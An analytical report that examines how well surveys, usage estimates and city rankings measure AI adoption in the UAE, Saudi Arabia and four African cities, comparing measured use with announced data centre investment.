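Microsoft estimates the share of people who use AI in each country. The Daily Tribune's *UAE Emerges as Leading Global AI Hub in Stanford AI Index 2026* reports a figure for employees from Stanford University's AI Index 2026. The National (2026) reports an OECD survey result for teachers, and Combs covers a study by the technology site Cybernews of app downloads.

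| Study | Group covered | What it counts | UAE result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | Working-age population | Use of a generative AI product, estimated from Microsoft's usage data | 64 percent, highest of any country |
| Stanford AI Index 2026, in The Daily Tribune | Employees | Regular use of AI at work | More than 80 percent |
| OECD, 2024, in The National | Teachers | Use of AI in their work | 75 percent, highest alongside Singapore |
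| Cybernews, in Combs | Populations of 64 countries | Downloads of the 100 most popular AI apps, relative to population | Third, after Singapore and Chile |

Microsoft's estimate comes closest to measuring AI adoption among residents in general. The company starts with data from its own products and adjusts for other devices, internet access and population, so the result could be off by several points. But the estimate for the United States was only 28 percent, and an error of that size wouldn't close the gap with the UAE.

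The figure for employees is less reliable. The Daily Tribune doesn't give the sample size or define "regularly". If the survey was online, it probably reached office staff more easily than construction workers or cleaners, who make up a large part of the UAE's workforce.

The OECD result is stronger, because the survey covered about 280,000 teachers and school leaders in 55 education systems. Three-quarters of UAE teachers were using AI in 2024, so the large courses of 2026 can't explain that figure. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE Teachers Emerge As Global Leaders In Classroom AI Adoption* notes that teachers in the countries with the highest use were the most likely to have had specialised training. Training may encourage use, but teachers who already use AI may be keener to sign up for it.

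"Use" can also mean only occasional use. Another study reported by The National found that almost half of UAE teachers used ChatGPT at least once a week, which is a much stricter measure than having used AI at all.

Downloads are the least precise of the four measures. Someone who installs three apps and abandons them adds more to the total than someone who uses one app every day. The UAE's many short-term residents could also inflate its result, because new arrivals add downloads while the people they replace leave the population count.

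### Do announcements and a small expatriate population flatter the UAE?

A sceptic could argue that the UAE looks better than it is for two reasons. Its governments announce many projects, and much of the evidence comes from their own press offices. It also has only about 11 million people, nearly nine in ten of them foreigners. Most of the foreigners came to work, so the country has few old people, who tend to use AI least.

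Age can have a large effect on a country's overall rate of AI use. In the Saudi regulator's figures, 55.7 percent of the youngest group, people in their twenties, use AI, compared with 14.8 percent of the oldest. At these rates, a country containing only these two groups would have an overall rate of 52 percent if nine in ten people were in their twenties, but 35 percent if the groups were equal in size.

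The objection about announcements is mostly right. The Chief AI Officers exist, but their results are unknown, and One Million Prompters has a target but no published count. Boston Consulting Group's study of 61 cities also found that strategies, dedicated teams and governance structures don't guarantee results, according to Cities Today's *AI readiness fails to guarantee city delivery*. But the study scores outcomes and adoption too, and it still ranks Dubai second, so the city's strength probably goes beyond plans and announcements.

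The objection about population is weaker. A small population doesn't by itself raise a percentage, and Microsoft's figure already leaves out children and the elderly. The UAE's working-age population is still younger than most, but it also includes many labourers and domestic workers, who probably use AI less than office staff. Singapore is a fairer comparison than a large, ageing country, since it is also small and rich, with many foreign workers. The UAE and Singapore are close in both Microsoft's estimates and the OECD survey.

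Expatriates are most of the people who live and work in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, so a measure of AI adoption there has to include their use. The AI Index found that adoption in the UAE is higher than its income per person would predict, so wealth alone is unlikely to explain it.

High AI use in the UAE is therefore probably real, but the government programmes may not have caused it. A country that attracts so many young professionals might use AI heavily even without Chief AI Officers. To isolate the programmes' effect, researchers would need to compare similar workers inside and outside them, or the same workers before and after training.

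## Does AI adoption in Saudi Arabia lag behind its investment in infrastructure?

AI adoption in Saudi Arabia lags behind the investment and data center capacity that the government and its companies have announced, but most of that capacity hasn't been built yet. Saudi companies seem to be about as far along with AI as companies in the UAE, so slow adoption is a weak explanation for Riyadh's 36th place.

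### Where the explanation came from

Unlike the October 2026 explanation, Counterpoint's public material does not link Riyadh's rank to a gap between AI adoption and infrastructure spending. Its 2025 release mentioned Riyadh only favourably, as one of the fastest-growing AI cities and one to watch in a "latent AI-city race". Marc Einstein also called the Middle East the region to watch.

A reporter probably supplied the explanation for Riyadh's rank in October, though the full report for paying clients may include a less flattering comment. The explanation was already common in the business press. On 2 September, TradeArabia's *Middle East 'leads in AI sovereignty strategy, but lags in adoption'* (2026) covered a study by the consultancy Accenture. Two weeks later, the chipmaker Intel made a similar point about Saudi Arabia in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia's Next Challenge Is Not Computing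 Power* (2026).

A city can grow quickly and still rank 36th because it started from a low base. For example, a city that goes from 20 AI initiatives to 40 has doubled its total but still has less than a third as many as a city that goes from 100 to 130.

Counterpoint didn't list the number of AI users among the inputs to its 2025 index, so low adoption could have lowered Riyadh's score only indirectly, for example through fewer recorded projects in hospitals or schools.

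### What Saudi Arabia has announced, and what is running

Saudi Arabia's investment plans have grown quickly. The national AI strategy of August 2020 aimed for about $20 billion of investment in data and AI by 2030 and a place among the world's top 15 AI nations, according to Communicate Online's *Is the Middle East ready for AI, or already ahead?* Counterpoint mentions a $100 billion initiative, which Bloomberg first reported in November 2024 as Project Transcendence, a plan worth up to $100 billion for data centres, start-ups and recruitment. It's unclear how much of the money has been spent.

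A gigawatt of AI data centre costs very roughly $50 billion, including the chips, so the whole $100 billion would buy about 2 gigawatts if none of it went to start-ups or staff.

Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched in May 2025, is responsible for much of the building. Majed describes a partnership between Humain and Nvidia to install 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for a 500-megawatt data centre project. Each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so this first delivery would use about 36 megawatts, or 7 percent of the planned capacity. The rest of the project depends on many more chips.

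| Stage | Capacity in megawatts |
|---|---|
| Humain's target for 2030 | 1,900 |
| Humain's project with Nvidia | 500 |
| Humain's first sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, which it began building in 2025 | up to 200 |
| All Saudi data centres running in early 2026 | 467 |

Humain's first sites presumably count towards its target, so the Humain rows overlap. The last row covers every operator and includes ordinary data centres that do little AI work. Humain expected its sites in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the first half of 2026. National capacity rose by only 27 megawatts in the first quarter, so the two sites can't both have been running at full size by the end of March.

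Chip supply is another limit. The Gulf doesn't make advanced chips, and Majed notes that its data centres are exposed to other countries' export controls. In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to Humain. By the same rough arithmetic, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 14 percent of the 500-megawatt project. Later approvals may have raised the limit.

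Some flattering rankings count planned computing capacity along with what is already running. The National's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025) reports a study by the data centre company TRG that put Saudi Arabia in the top three for computing power. That ranking can't be based only on what was running, because Saudi data centres of all kinds had 440 megawatts in 2025, less than 1 percent of the world's capacity. TRG's spokesman also cautioned that computing power is "just one piece of a much larger puzzle".

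The World Bank's World Development Report 2026 placed Saudi Arabia among the top ten countries for private AI investment, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks among world's top 10 for private AI investment* (2026). This is better evidence of investment, but it probably misses much of what the state spends. Measures of private AI investment usually count money that investors put into AI companies, so they may leave out a data centre that a state-owned company pays for. One or two large deals can also lift a mid-sized economy into the top ten.

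The property consultancy JLL forecasts that Riyadh will lead the growth of AI data centres in the Middle East, according to the Saudi communications ministry, MCIT.

Saudi Arabia's data centres currently have a running capacity of about 13 watts for each of the country's roughly 35 million residents. The United States has well over 100 watts per resident, although many of its data centres serve users abroad. By this measure, Saudi Arabia has little working infrastructure for AI adoption to lag behind.

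### How many people and companies use AI

Studies of AI use in Saudi Arabia have asked different groups different questions. The regulator's survey, reported in Arab News, covers internet users. Two other studies cover the Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six states that includes Saudi Arabia and the UAE. One, reported in the energy magazine OGN, looks at companies and other organisations, and the other, by Boston Consulting Group and reported in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, looks at employees.

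Three more give results for Saudi organisations alone:

- The software company ServiceNow scored their AI maturity, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia and UAE AI Spending Rises as Enterprise Execution Lags*.
- The Swiss business school IMD ranked 70 countries, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia achieves leading positions in AI indicators* (2026).
- A survey in Narayanan (2026), in *Saudi banks accelerate AI adoption as cyber risks mount*, covers financial institutions.

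| Study | Group covered | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi regulator, in Arab News | Saudi internet users | Use of AI tools during 2025 | 45.2 percent |
| Boston Consulting Group, in Gulf News | Frontline workers in the Gulf | Regular use of generative AI | 78 percent, 27 points above the world average |
| Survey in OGN | Gulf organisations | AI in at least one business function | 84 percent, up from 62 percent in 2023 |
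| ServiceNow, in MENA Startup Digest | 100 Saudi executives, out of 4,500 in 19 countries | Maturity, including leadership, data, talent and value | 50 out of 100 (UAE: 48) |
| IMD, in Arab News | 70 countries | Corporate AI adoption | Saudi Arabia fourth |
| Survey in Narayanan | Saudi financial institutions | Expectation of full-scale AI within 12 months | 67 percent |

The regulator's figure is the best guide to AI use among ordinary residents. It more than doubled in a year, so the 2024 share must have been below 22.6 percent. That share was the latest full-year figure when Counterpoint published its 2025 edition in July 2025, so a claim that Saudi adoption was low would have been fairer then than when the ranks circulated again fifteen months later.

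Young people account for much of the total. Use among those aged 10 to 19 was 53.4 percent, only slightly below the rate for people in their twenties. Some of this use is probably for homework, which matters less to the economy than use in a hospital or a factory.

Saudi Arabia seems to be behind the UAE in individual use of AI. Microsoft's estimates for late 2025 put the UAE first and, as Majed notes, Qatar tenth, with Saudi Arabia outside the top ten. The regulator's figure can't be compared directly with Microsoft's figure for the UAE, because the regulator's is a share of internet users and Microsoft's is a share of working-age people. But Microsoft used the same method for every country, so its ranking is informative.

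The 78 percent in Gulf News and the regulator's figure cover very different groups, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Boston Consulting Group generally uses "frontline" for employees who aren't managers, and a survey of employees leaves out children, pensioners and people without jobs. The survey also covers the whole Gulf, so heavy use in the UAE could account for part of the result.

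### Wide but shallow use in companies

Most Gulf companies now use some AI, but few seem to have changed how they work because of it. Only 11 percent of the organisations covered in OGN's article earn anything from their AI. The article's figures probably come from the consultancy McKinsey, whose 2023 survey of Gulf companies also gave a figure of 62 percent.

The 84 percent figure for Gulf companies is close to the global average and perhaps slightly below it. Communicate Online cites Stanford University's AI Index for a worldwide figure of 88 percent in 2025. The AI Index takes its company figures from McKinsey's global survey, so the two numbers should be roughly comparable.

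The threshold of "at least one business function" is also very low. A bank with 10,000 employees meets it if its marketing team drafts emails with a chatbot, just as it would if AI handled every loan application.

Saudi banks illustrate the difference. Two-thirds of financial institutions in Narayanan's article expect to deploy AI at full scale within a year, which implies most haven't done so yet. Their significant uses so far are mainly in support functions. If a bank uses AI to summarise internal documents, its customers may never notice.

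Other studies describe much the same problem:

- Infobip, a company that sells cloud communication services, found that organisations in the UAE and Saudi Arabia struggle to move from isolated uses to large, integrated ones. TradeArabia's *AI adoption grows in UAE, Saudi but major challenges remain* (2026) says its study concerned how they deal with customers and citizens.
- Nearly four in five Gulf organisations include AI in their strategic plans, but far fewer have the foundations to carry those plans out on a large scale, according to the consultancy Roland Berger's *AI across the Gulf*.
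- Accenture found that the Middle East leads in strategy and foundations for AI sovereignty, meaning control over its own AI, and that capability and adoption now need to catch up.

All three companies have something to sell to clients stuck at the pilot stage, so they have reason to find this problem. So do the Deloitte and PwC partners who argue for moving beyond experiments in *Saudi Arabia's AI race shifts from adoption to returns* (Hussain, 2026). But their claims agree with the results from banks and with OGN's 11 percent, which makes the general picture believable.

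ServiceNow's study is weak evidence of a lag, although it covers both spending and results. Saudi organisations raised their AI spending by 124 percent in a year, while their maturity score rose by 17 percent, from about 43 to 50. Comparing these growth rates is unfair because the score would have had to rise from 43 to 96 out of 100 in a single year to keep pace with spending. Almost any country that doubled its spending would appear to lag by this test. The study also counts what companies spend on AI in general, rather than what the state invests in data centres.

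### How much does IMD's fourth place count against a lag?

IMD's ranking is the strongest published evidence that Saudi companies are ahead of most others in adopting AI. It placed the country fourth for corporate AI adoption and fourth for carrying out its national AI strategy. If investment in infrastructure were far ahead of the use of AI, the adoption rank should be much lower.

IMD's rankings usually combine statistics with a survey of executives, who rate conditions in their own country. If the adoption result comes from that survey, it measures how widely executives think companies use AI. Saudi executives constantly hear about AI from their government, which could raise their estimates. The article was also written by the Saudi state news agency, which had a strong incentive to select the country's best results.

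A country can rank fourth with a score of only 50 out of 100 if companies everywhere are at an early stage of adopting AI.

New company registrations are weaker evidence. Middle East AI News' *Saudi AI registrations triple; Dubai, Abu Dhabi top smart cities index* reports 19,638 AI business registrations by the end of 2025, up 240 percent from 2021. That implies about 5,800 in 2021. Registering a business is cheap, and it shows that someone hopes to sell AI but not that they have customers.

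### Why use might trail investment

The simplest explanation for a lag is that a data centre takes a year or more to build, and a company then has to choose a task for AI, prepare its data, train its staff and check the results. Ismail (2025), in *Kearney*, reports that Rodolphe Lomer, a senior partner at Kearney, expects Saudi spending on AI and its infrastructure to lift the country's cities in global rankings over the next decade. On that timescale, low use a year or two after the investment would be normal.

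Most AI use doesn't depend on local data centres. An accountant in Riyadh can open a chatbot that runs on servers in Europe. Saudi use doubled in 2025, before Humain's first sites opened. Local capacity matters more to ministries and banks, because Saudi rules require some sensitive data to stay in the country. A time lag between investment and adoption is most plausible for these organisations.

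Access to the technology no longer seems to be the main obstacle for companies, according to the industry leaders in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia moves from AI investment to implementation* (2026). That leaves three other common explanations.

Majed sees significant gaps in skills and innovation across the Gulf, although the Saudi Data and AI Authority runs large training programmes. MCIT says Saudi Arabia ranks fourth in the world for attracting international talent, and the World Bank also considers it attractive to AI specialists. The country may still have too few of them, because Saudi organisations more than doubled their AI spending in a year and probably couldn't double their skilled staff as quickly.

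OGN's article attributes the low earnings from AI to gaps in talent, governance and the redesign of work. Poorly organised data can also be an obstacle. A hospital can buy a good diagnostic system and get little from it if its patient records are on paper or in incompatible databases. This may be less of a problem for government data, since the World Bank treats Saudi Arabia as a model for combining it, but private companies don't necessarily benefit from that.

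Language could explain part of Saudi Arabia's gap with the UAE. Only about 1 percent of web pages are in Arabic, so AI models have had much less Arabic than English to learn from. More than half of Saudi residents are citizens, most of whom presumably prefer Arabic, while the UAE's foreign majority often works in English. Qatar, which has a similarly large share of foreign residents, also does well in Microsoft's estimates.

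Humain launched an Arabic chatbot, Humain Chat, in August 2025 to try to fill the gap. AI use grew rapidly that year, which suggests that language didn't prevent adoption altogether. Language may matter more for specialised work, where a mistake in legal or medical Arabic can have serious consequences.

### What if Saudi Arabia is building for export?

Saudi Arabia may instead be building data centres mainly to sell computing power abroad. In that case, low local use wouldn't be a failure, just as low domestic oil consumption wouldn't be a failure of its oil industry.

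The economics support this reading. The Gulf states' revenue and influence from oil are beginning to shrink, and *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026), a primer for the Middle East Institute, describes AI as their hedge against that. They can offer cheap electricity. Majed puts industrial tariffs in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi at 5 to 7 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a fifth to a seventh of the UK average.

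That is a large advantage for a 500-megawatt data centre, which would use about 4.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full load. The electricity would cost about $260 million at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with nearly $1.6 billion at six times that price.

Humain's choice of partners also suggests that it aims to serve customers abroad. In November 2025 it expanded its partnership with Nvidia in an announcement that also involved xAI, the American company behind the chatbot Grok, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. xAI and AWS serve customers around the world, so they could use all of a Saudi data centre's capacity without having any Saudi users. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, servers assembled in Saudi Arabia are also reaching other markets in the region.

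The export explanation fits Saudi Arabia's planned infrastructure better than what already exists. The capacity running in 2025 predates Humain's first sites, and much of it presumably serves Saudi banks, telecoms operators and public bodies. The government clearly also wants more AI use at home. It made 2026 the national Year of Artificial Intelligence and pays for large training programmes.

### Does a national lag tell us much about Riyadh?

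Nearly all the figures above are for Saudi Arabia or the whole Gulf. Riyadh has about a fifth of the country's population, so its rate of AI use could be very different from the national rate. For example, if the city had a fifth of Saudi internet users and 60 percent of them used AI, the national figure would still be 45.2 percent if the rate elsewhere were 41.5 percent.

Riyadh probably is above the national average, because ministries, bank headquarters and many office jobs are there.

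Majed's post for Oxford Economics does discuss cities, but its argument is nearly the reverse of the one that circulated in October. Majed sees early adoption as the Gulf cities' strength and building infrastructure as the open question. Majed is fairly optimistic about building, but warns that cooling needs scarce water and that the region's sovereign wealth funds have many competing priorities. However, the post's evidence of high adoption comes from the UAE and Qatar, so it doesn't establish much about Riyadh.

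### Which reading fits the data best?

Saudi Arabia's AI plans are far ahead of both use and construction, but there is little sign that use lags behind the infrastructure already running. Companies use AI widely but not deeply. Exports will probably matter more as Humain's larger sites open.

Even this modest lag doesn't explain why Riyadh ranked so far below Dubai. ServiceNow scored Saudi Arabia 50 and the UAE 48, but it surveyed only 100 executives in each country, so the gap is too small to mean much. Infobip found the same difficulty in both countries. If shallow use by companies had pushed Riyadh to 36th, it should have hurt Dubai and Abu Dhabi as well.

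Individual use of AI differs more between the two countries, but it doesn't correspond closely to Counterpoint's rankings. San Francisco ranked fifth in both editions, even though Microsoft's estimate of individual use in the United States is low.

Start-ups and universities are more promising explanations, because Counterpoint did include them in 2025. According to headlines that InDiplomacy lists, Riyadh climbed 60 places that year to 23rd in a ranking of start-up cities by the research firm Startup Genome, but that ranking covers only emerging start-up cities and leaves out the established leaders. Two of the country's best-known technical universities are also outside Riyadh. King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals is in Dhahran, and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology is near Jeddah. If Counterpoint credits university output to the city where the campus is, neither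 helps Riyadh.

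## Are African cities among the world's leading users of AI?

The claim that African cities are among the world's leading users of AI comes from Boston Consulting Group's (BCG) Intelligent Cities Index 2026, not from Counterpoint's index, which was also in the news in October 2026. The claim is probably right about residents who are online but probably wrong about whole populations, because measured AI use in Egypt, Morocco and Nigeria is below the world average.

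BCG announced on 27 July that residents of cities in Africa, Asia and the Middle East were among the most active and enthusiastic users of generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images. *African cities rank among world’s most enthusiastic AI adopters* (Gibson, 2026), a South African trade news article from September, limited the claim to Africa. In October, allAfrica republished a similar article from the Lagos newspaper This Day.

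### How BCG scores a city

*BCG's Intelligent Cities Index 2026* (Awad, Mourtada et al., 2026) assesses how 61 cities in 39 countries use technology to serve residents and businesses. The cities were chosen by economic output and "intelligent city relevance", which the report doesn't define. Only four are African: Lagos, Johannesburg, Casablanca and Cairo. Nairobi, Accra and Kigali are missing, so the results can't be generalised to African cities as a whole.

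The index has 35 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and then into five domains.

| Domain | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 25 percent | Quality of life, economic opportunity, and how much technology helps residents with everyday tasks |
| Strategy | 10 percent | Whether the city has an official strategy, and how specific and broad it is |
| Adoption | 25 percent | Residents' use of generative AI and feelings about it, government websites, city apps, and the number of active technology projects |
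| Ways of working | 15 percent | A dedicated government unit, and partnerships with companies |
| Enablers | 25 percent | Data platforms, connected devices, internet speed, start-up funding and technology graduates |

Unlike Counterpoint, BCG publishes these weights, but it does not publish the weights of the dimensions and indicators inside each domain. It scales four core indicators by the 75th percentile, the level that the top quarter of cities reach. This presumably stops one exceptional city from lowering the other cities' scores.

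Each city's total score places it in one of four maturity tiers. In 2026, Leading cities scored 80 to 85, Accelerating cities 67 to 78, Emerging cities 52 to 64 and Developing cities 34 to 48.

### The results for the four cities

All four African cities are in the Developing tier and hold the bottom four places. Johannesburg scored 47, Casablanca 46, Cairo 43 and Lagos 34. The only other city in the tier is Budapest, one point above Johannesburg.

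Gibson attributes their low tier to weak digital infrastructure and a lack of start-up funding, but these can't fully explain it. Both belong to the enablers domain, which makes up a quarter of the total score, so a city with zero for enablers and 70 for everything else would still score 52.5 and probably reach the Emerging tier. Even if Lagos scored zero for enablers, its other four domains would average only about 45, so it must also be weak in one or more of outcomes, strategy and ways of working. The same calculation for Johannesburg gives about 63, so poor enablers could explain more of its result.

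BCG doesn't publish numerical adoption scores for cities. It colour-codes each city's adoption tier and lists the top ten, which include Casablanca but not the other three. If Casablanca scored 80 for adoption, for example, adoption would contribute 20 of its 46 points, and its other domains would average about 35.

Casablanca's place in that top ten isn't necessarily due to AI. Generative AI is one of four dimensions in the adoption domain, and Gibson says the city also did very well for the use of city apps, which don't have to involve AI. If the four dimensions have equal weight, generative AI accounts for about 6 points out of 100, so Lagos could go from zero to full marks on it and still come last.

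### What the survey of residents measured

The claim that African cities are among the leading users of AI rests mainly on a chart in BCG's report. The chart places each city by how much its residents use generative AI and how they feel about AI's future impact. BCG sorts the cities into four groups, from "reserved observers" to "AI enthusiasts", and all four African cities are among the enthusiasts. The axes run from low to high without any numbers, so the chart doesn't show how far Lagos is ahead of London.

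Awad and colleagues don't give the survey questions, the number of respondents or the method of recruiting them. BCG's *Cities of Choice 4.0*, a separate study, discloses more. It reports surveying 24,000 residents across 80 cities, an average of 300 per city. With a random sample of 300, a result of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 6 points, enough to change the order of cities with similar scores.

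The survey seems to have asked how often people use AI. BCG's *世界の「デジタル先進都市」ランキングを発表、東京 35 位、大阪は 56 位* (2026), a release for the Japanese press, describes the measure as frequency of use and puts Osaka lowest of all the cities. Ranking cities by frequency can give a different order from ranking them by the share of people who use AI. A city where a fifth of residents use a chatbot every day and the rest never do has more total use than one where everybody uses it once a week.

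The chart shows use and attitude separately, but the generative AI dimension of the adoption score includes both. A city whose residents are hopeful about AI can therefore score well on adoption even if they use it only moderately.

The recruitment method matters most for the African results. International surveys of city residents often use online panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires. Suppose half the people in one city are online and 60 percent of them use AI, while in another city 95 percent are online and 50 percent of them use it. An online survey would put the first city ahead by 60 percent to 50. If people who are offline don't use AI, the second city leads by about 48 percent to 30 among all residents.

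About 130 million people in Nigeria, more than half of the population, are offline, according to TechRound. Lagos is surely better connected than the rest of the country, but an online panel would still miss many of its poorest and oldest residents. It isn't known whether BCG used such a panel or corrected the results for age and income.

The optimism is easier to believe because another survey found it too. According to The Star's *Developing nations expect AI productivity boost soon, UN finds* (2025), the United Nations Development Programme surveyed 21 countries and found that about 70 percent of people in countries with low or medium human development expected AI to raise productivity.

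BCG goes further and describes a "virtuous circle", in which good experiences with AI make people optimistic and optimism leads to more use. A comparison of cities at one moment can't establish cause and effect. More than half of the population of Cairo, Casablanca and Lagos is under 35, and young people could both use AI more and be more optimistic about it without either causing the other.

### Measured use in Nigeria, South Africa, Morocco and Egypt

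No published count of AI users exists for the four cities, but two sets of national figures are available, and they give very different impressions. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Kemp (2026) reports a survey by GWI, a consumer research company, of more than 240,000 internet users aged 16 and over in 54 economies. Capital FM's *Kenya ranks first globally on AI usage* lists more of the survey's African results.

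| | Microsoft, first half of 2025 | Microsoft, first quarter of 2026 | GWI, late 2025 (internet users only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 19.3 percent | 23.1 percent | 89.9 percent |
| Egypt | 12.5 percent | 14.8 percent | 93.4 percent |
| Morocco | 10.5 percent | 11.7 percent | not listed |
| Nigeria | 8.7 percent | 10.1 percent | 89.4 percent |
| Kenya | 7.8 percent | 8.7 percent | 97.5 percent |
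| United States | 26.3 percent | 31.3 percent | 71.5 percent |
| World | 15.1 percent | 17.8 percent | 81.2 percent |

The gap between estimates of AI use is most extreme for Kenya. In *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, Whitehead (2026) compares GWI's figure of 97.5 percent, the highest in its survey, with Microsoft's 8.7 percent, about half the world average.

GWI defines AI use very broadly, as the use of any AI tool in the past month, including AI features inside office software. Reframed's *South Africa’s AI adoption is outpacing the continent* notes that this also covers the AI summary at the top of a Google search, which is hard to avoid.

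About 79.6 percent of South Africans are online, so GWI's 89.9 percent of internet users would be about 72 percent of the population. Leaving out people who are offline explains only about 18 of the 67 points between the two estimates. The other 49 or so must come from the broad definition, from people's own reports of what they do, and from users whom Microsoft misses.

Microsoft probably misses some AI users, because its estimates start from use of its own products. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an adjustment for mobile use. In a country where most people go online by phone, Microsoft observes fewer of them directly, so its estimate depends heavily on that adjustment.

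The Nigerian figure is a regional average rather than a measurement of Nigeria. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft assigns such averages to countries for which it has too little data. Nigeria has the same figure as eleven other countries, including Ghana, Mali and Niger, in all three periods that Microsoft reports. Nigeria's true rate could be well above or below 10 percent.

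South Africa, Egypt and Morocco appear to have their own estimates, and only South Africa's is above the world average. The three countries are not catching up quickly either. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of users rose by about 20 percent in South Africa, 18 percent in Egypt and 11 percent in Morocco, compared with 18 percent worldwide. BCG uses the phrase "strongest GenAI momentum" to mean a combination of high use and high optimism, not rapid growth.

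Later figures show a widening gap between rich and poor countries. In the second quarter of 2026, AI use reached 28.8 percent in the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news item on Microsoft's next report. The gap was 12.6 points, up from 12.1 in the previous quarter.

### Could the cities be far ahead of their countries?

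A big city almost certainly uses more AI than the villages around it, so low national figures don't by themselves disprove BCG's claim. But they do limit how high a city's rate can plausibly be.

Greater Cairo has about a fifth of Egypt's population. If 30 percent of its working-age residents used generative AI, close to the US average, the rate in the rest of Egypt would have to be about 11 percent to match Microsoft's national figure, which is quite believable. If Cairo matched Singapore's 63.4 percent, the rate in the rest of the country, including Alexandria, would have to be below 3 percent, which isn't believable. So AI use in Cairo may well be close to the US average, but it's very unlikely to match that of the leading cities, unless Microsoft's figure for Egypt is much too low.

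Casablanca's position is harder to explain. BCG ranks it in the top ten for adoption, but Microsoft's estimate for Morocco is lower than those for Egypt and South Africa, even though about nine in ten Moroccans are online. Casablanca has only about a tenth of Morocco's people, so its rate could be well above the national rate. But heavy use of city apps and government websites seems a likelier reason for its ranking.

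BCG's finding is better supported if it describes only people who are online. Dividing Microsoft's figure for South Africa by the share of South Africans online gives a rate of about 29 percent among internet users. The rate in the United States, where nearly everyone is online, is about a third. South Africans with internet access seem to use generative AI almost as much as Americans do, and in GWI's survey they report using AI more.

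### How people can use AI without local data centres

A city can have high AI use and poor infrastructure because chatbots can run on servers abroad. For a student in Lagos, the distance adds perhaps a tenth of a second to each answer. Saudi Arabia plans roughly the opposite, with data centre projects well ahead of local use.

Most of what BCG counts as infrastructure makes little difference to that student. Connected sensors, test districts for new technology and funded local start-ups may help a city government, but people don't need them to use a chatbot. Internet speed is the main exception, though text chat works on a fairly slow connection.

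Foreign companies also supply the models, some for free. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that use of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, is two to four times higher in Africa than elsewhere. A free model is the only realistic choice for many people, since a typical $20 monthly subscription is a large expense on a low income.

People may also encounter AI without choosing to, through services they already use. Safaricom, the Kenyan telecoms company, uses it for customer care and fraud detection in its M-Pesa payment service, according to Capital FM.

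### Where a phone is no longer enough

The first limit is the phone itself, because a basic phone can't run a chatbot app. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) points out that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone. Power cuts are less of an obstacle to an individual, who can charge a phone while the electricity is on, than to a clinic that needs desktop computers and a router all day and can't pay for a generator.

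Data is expensive too. In many poorer countries, a 5-gigabyte mobile package costs more than 15 percent of the average person's total budget, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Text chat uses very little data. If a question and its answer use 100 kilobytes, 5 gigabytes would cover about 50,000 exchanges, but only about five hours of ordinary video. The difficulty for a poor household is affording any package at all, though voice or video assistants would use one up much faster than text would.

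Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries where most people speak a language with little digital text use AI less, even after allowing for income and internet access. The four African cities are partly protected because many of their residents can work in English, French or standard Arabic. But a market trader in Lagos who mostly speaks Yoruba, or one in Casablanca who speaks Moroccan Arabic, is likely to get worse answers from AI than an office worker using English or French.

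This gap may be closing. Microsoft reports that models have improved markedly on a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Yoruba. Developers can also adapt existing models. *Africa moves from AI ambition to action* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Nigeria has built AI for local languages on openly published models. That October article covers a different BCG study, which compares the AI readiness of more than 75 economies and does not measure how much a city's residents use AI.

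The same study names skills as the biggest barrier to faster adoption in Africa. Microsoft's figures for the whole Global South suggest why. About 89 percent of people there have electricity, 66 percent have internet access and 48 percent have basic digital skills, but only 15 percent use generative AI. The Global North's rate of AI use is 1.8 times the South's, but only about 1.2 times among people with digital skills.

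Weak local infrastructure matters most in public services. A resident of Cairo can ask a foreign chatbot how to renew a licence, but the chatbot can't issue one. The city needs digital records, a way to confirm who is applying, and staff who can correct mistakes, and residents' enthusiasm for chatbots doesn't provide those. Governments in developing countries told the World Bank that skills and connectivity were the main obstacles for staff who deal with the public, and that poor data was the main obstacle in back-office work. Abu Dhabi's TAMM app can renew a licence because the government built the systems behind it.

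## Why do other city rankings give different answers?

Other rankings disagree with Counterpoint's mainly because they measure different things. Counterpoint gives a lot of weight to recorded AI projects and government programmes. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) also scores residents' opinions and the quality of city life. The Swiss business school IMD surveys only residents, and The Observer's index gives more weight to research, investment and companies.

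IMD's *Smart City Index* (2026) ranks 148 cities by residents' views of their city's infrastructure and the technology available to them. The questions cover health and safety, mobility, activities, opportunities and governance. IMD surveys about 120 residents per city each year and combines the last three years' results, weighting them 3:2:1 from newest to oldest. The combined result has a margin of error of about 6 points on a single yes-or-no question, though a score built from many questions should have a smaller margin. AI isn't one of the listed areas, so the index ranks smart cities rather than AI cities.

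The Observer's index covers 57 cities in 36 countries and uses 50 indicators, according to Al Bayan. Its categories are the operating environment (rules and institutions), public investment, private investment, development, research, commercial activity and infrastructure.

| | Counterpoint 2026 | BCG 2026 | IMD 2026 | The Observer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities ranked | 100 | 61 | 148 | 57 |
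| Singapore | 1 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Dubai | 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Abu Dhabi | 3 | 20 | 10 | 11 |
| Riyadh | outside the top 10 | 33 | 24 | 12 or lower, if included |
| London | 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 or lower |
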